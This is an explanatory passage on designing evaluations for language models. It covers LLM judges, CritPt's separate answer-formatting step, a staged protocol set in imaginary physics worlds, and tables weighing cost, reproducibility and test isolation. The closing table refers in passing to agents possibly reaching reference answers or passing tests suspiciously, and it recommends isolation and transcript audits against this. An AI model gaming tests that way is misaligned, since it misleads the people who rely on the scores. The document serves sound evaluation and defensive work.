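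An evaluator can't always tell in advance which judge to trust. In *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds*, Zhang (2026) used a Claude judge and a GPT judge and had a person review their disagreements. The GPT judge was right in 14 of 17 disagreements on one set of physics tasks but only 2 of 12 on another. On a third set, it flagged forbidden words that were not in the response, or words that were not on the forbidden list. A text search could have caught the first kind of error.

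### CritPt's separate formatting step

In the physics benchmark CritPt, the solver extracts its own answer. It first works through the problem in ordinary language and mathematics and states its final answer. It then receives a template for a short Python function and is told to fill in its answer without reasoning further. Zhu and colleagues separated the steps because converting a calculation into code too early can distort it, and because models write their answers in different styles.

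A program then runs the function in a sandbox and compares the result with the expert's answer. It checks whether numbers match within a tolerance the expert chose, compares formulas using algebra software, and tests functions on sample inputs. In the published example, one answer is (1 − 4*x*/5)², where *x* is the error rate of a quantum operation. A solver that enters 1 − 8*x*/5 + 16*x*²/25 should also pass, because the two expressions are equal.

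The extra step prevents many formatting errors, but the solver could miscopy its answer or change it while filling in the template. An evaluator can check for this by comparing the function with the final answer from the first step.

### Dividing the solver's work

Zhang's protocol, published in July 2026, also divides the problem itself into stages. It uses three imaginary worlds with different physics. In one, force is proportional to velocity instead of acceleration (*F* = *mv*). Another follows Aristotle's mechanics. In Decay World, every measurable quantity shrinks by 1% per second. The solver goes through four stages:

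1. Work out rules from a list of observations.
2. Rewrite the rules so that someone else could apply them.
3. Use the rules to predict what happens in new situations.
4. Review the earlier work for errors.

Each stage starts a new session. The solver receives the final text of its earlier work but not the reasoning behind it. Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each made five attempts in each world. The table shows where the 15 attempts first failed. The self-review doesn't affect whether an attempt passes.

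| World | Passed | Failed at finding rules | Failed at rewriting | Failed at prediction | Only fault: disorganised rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *F* = *mv* | 6 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| Aristotle | 6 | 5 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Decay World | 0 | 8 | 4 | 3 | Not assessed |

With only a single final mark, the first two worlds would look equally hard, and for the same reason. The results for each stage show that each model had a different weakness in the *F* = *mv* world. Gemini failed to find the rules in four of its five attempts, Claude introduced errors into correct rules while rewriting them in two, and GPT-5.5 found the right rules every time but organised them badly in three. Five attempts per model are too few to establish that these differences are stable.

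The protocol still carries early mistakes forward, because each stage builds on the solver's own earlier answer. Across the three worlds, solvers failed the second stage in 14 of the 17 attempts where they had failed the first, but in only 8 of the 28 where they had passed it. Some of this difference may arise because weaker models fail both stages for separate reasons.

Giving the solver a correct answer before the next stage helps separate these explanations. CritPt does this with smaller questions that lead up to its main problems. GPT-5, a 2025 model, averaged 15.3% on these questions when it continued from its own answers and 20.0% when it received the expert's answer to each previous question. Some of the improvement may come from hints that a correct answer gives about the next question, as well as from avoiding inherited mistakes.

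The solver's own review is a poor substitute for checking each stage. Thirty of Zhang's attempts contained an error in the first three stages, and in 22 of those the models wrongly reported no earlier error.

When a second model does part of the work, its abilities can also affect the score. Yan, Sawada and Goyal (2025), in *Cascaded Information Disclosure for Generalized Evaluation of Problem Solving Capabilities*, hid the options of multiple-choice questions while the solver reasoned. The solver itself or a second model then saw the reasoning and the options, and chose the best match. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the gap between the best and worst solvers fell from 37.4 points to 21.2 when each solver matched its own reasoning, and to 12.1 when GPT-4o did the matching. Yan and colleagues conclude that ordinary tests exaggerate the differences between models.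 But GPT-4o may also have narrowed the gap by recognising the right option when a solver's reasoning was weak, even though it was told not to solve the problem.

### Cost, reproducibility and realism

| Design | Cost and delay | Reproducibility | Ease of inspection | Realism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match or extraction with fixed rules | Almost nothing per answer | Same verdict every time | A person can trace each verdict to a rule | Suits short answers only |
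| One judge call | A fee and often a few seconds per answer | Changes with the prompt and model version | Gives reasons, which may not explain the verdict | Allows open-ended work |
| Program with a judge as fallback | Judge fees only for unmatched answers | Fixed for answers the program accepts | Easy if the log records which scorer decided | Allows short answers in free wording |
| Several judges | Multiplies the fees; parallel calls limit the delay | Steadier than one judge | Disagreements show which items need review | Same as one judge |
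| Fully isolated pipeline | Setup work and new containers for each test | Others can recompute verdicts from stored evidence | More code to review | Allows real coding, but not every kind of task |

Much of the time and money goes into preparing tasks before the first run. A CritPt problem takes experts more than 40 hours to create, whereas conversion to SplitBench cost a median of about $10 per task, according to Houlamy and colleagues. Independent checks of the references, like VADE's, add to this preparation.

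A judge's verdicts are harder to reproduce than you would expect from its settings. Yue and colleagues gave Claude 3 the same instructions in five wordings, and its accuracy ranged from 77.1% to 85.5%. Two versions of GPT-4o scored 81.7% and 87.5%. Setting a judge's temperature, which controls randomness, to zero doesn't guarantee identical verdicts. Lail and Markham found that averaging eight calls at temperature zero raised accuracy from 72.5% to 77.1%, which would be impossible if all eight had returned the same scores.

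As a practical compromise, *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) uses fixed programs to score answers wherever the answers allow it, and a small judge model for the rest. The researchers run the judge on their own hardware with fixed software, which makes its output almost deterministic. Two judges from other model families then re-grade some of the answers, in case the first judge makes systematic errors.

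More stages can also make a test less realistic. Hiding multiple-choice options brings a question closer to what a user would ask, but a working physicist could use notes from the previous stage. A protocol that withholds those notes is more useful for finding out why a solver fails than for predicting how well it would do the whole job.

### Choosing a design

The table lists the simplest design that deals with the main risks in each case. "Routine testing" means a wrong score would waste some time, and "high stakes" means a published ranking or a decision to deploy a model depends on the score. None of these designs stops the solver from using answers it memorised in training.

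| Can the solver act? | Must its code run? | Is there one correct answer? | What depends on the score? | Design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Yes, in a predictable form | Routine testing | Extraction and a fixed comparison |
| No | No | Yes, in many possible forms | Routine testing or high stakes | Strict program with a judge or trained checker as fallback; for high stakes, a hand-marked sample |
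| No | No | No | Routine testing | One judge with a rubric and any source material |
| No | No | No | High stakes | Judges from several developers, with people settling disagreements |
| No | Yes | Either | Routine testing or high stakes | Fresh container for the code, with outputs compared outside it |
| Yes | No | Yes | Routine testing or high stakes | Reference kept off the agent's computer; a separate program reads the submission |
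| Yes | No | No | Routine testing or high stakes | Submission copied to a separate judge; for high stakes, several judges and a transcript audit |
| Yes | Yes | Either | Routine testing | Fresh container for the tests, with a person reviewing suspicious passes |
| Yes | Yes | Yes, for each test input | High stakes | Split verification, an audit of the tests and a review of transcripts |
| Yes | Yes | No | High stakes | Isolated run, with judges outside the container and human review |
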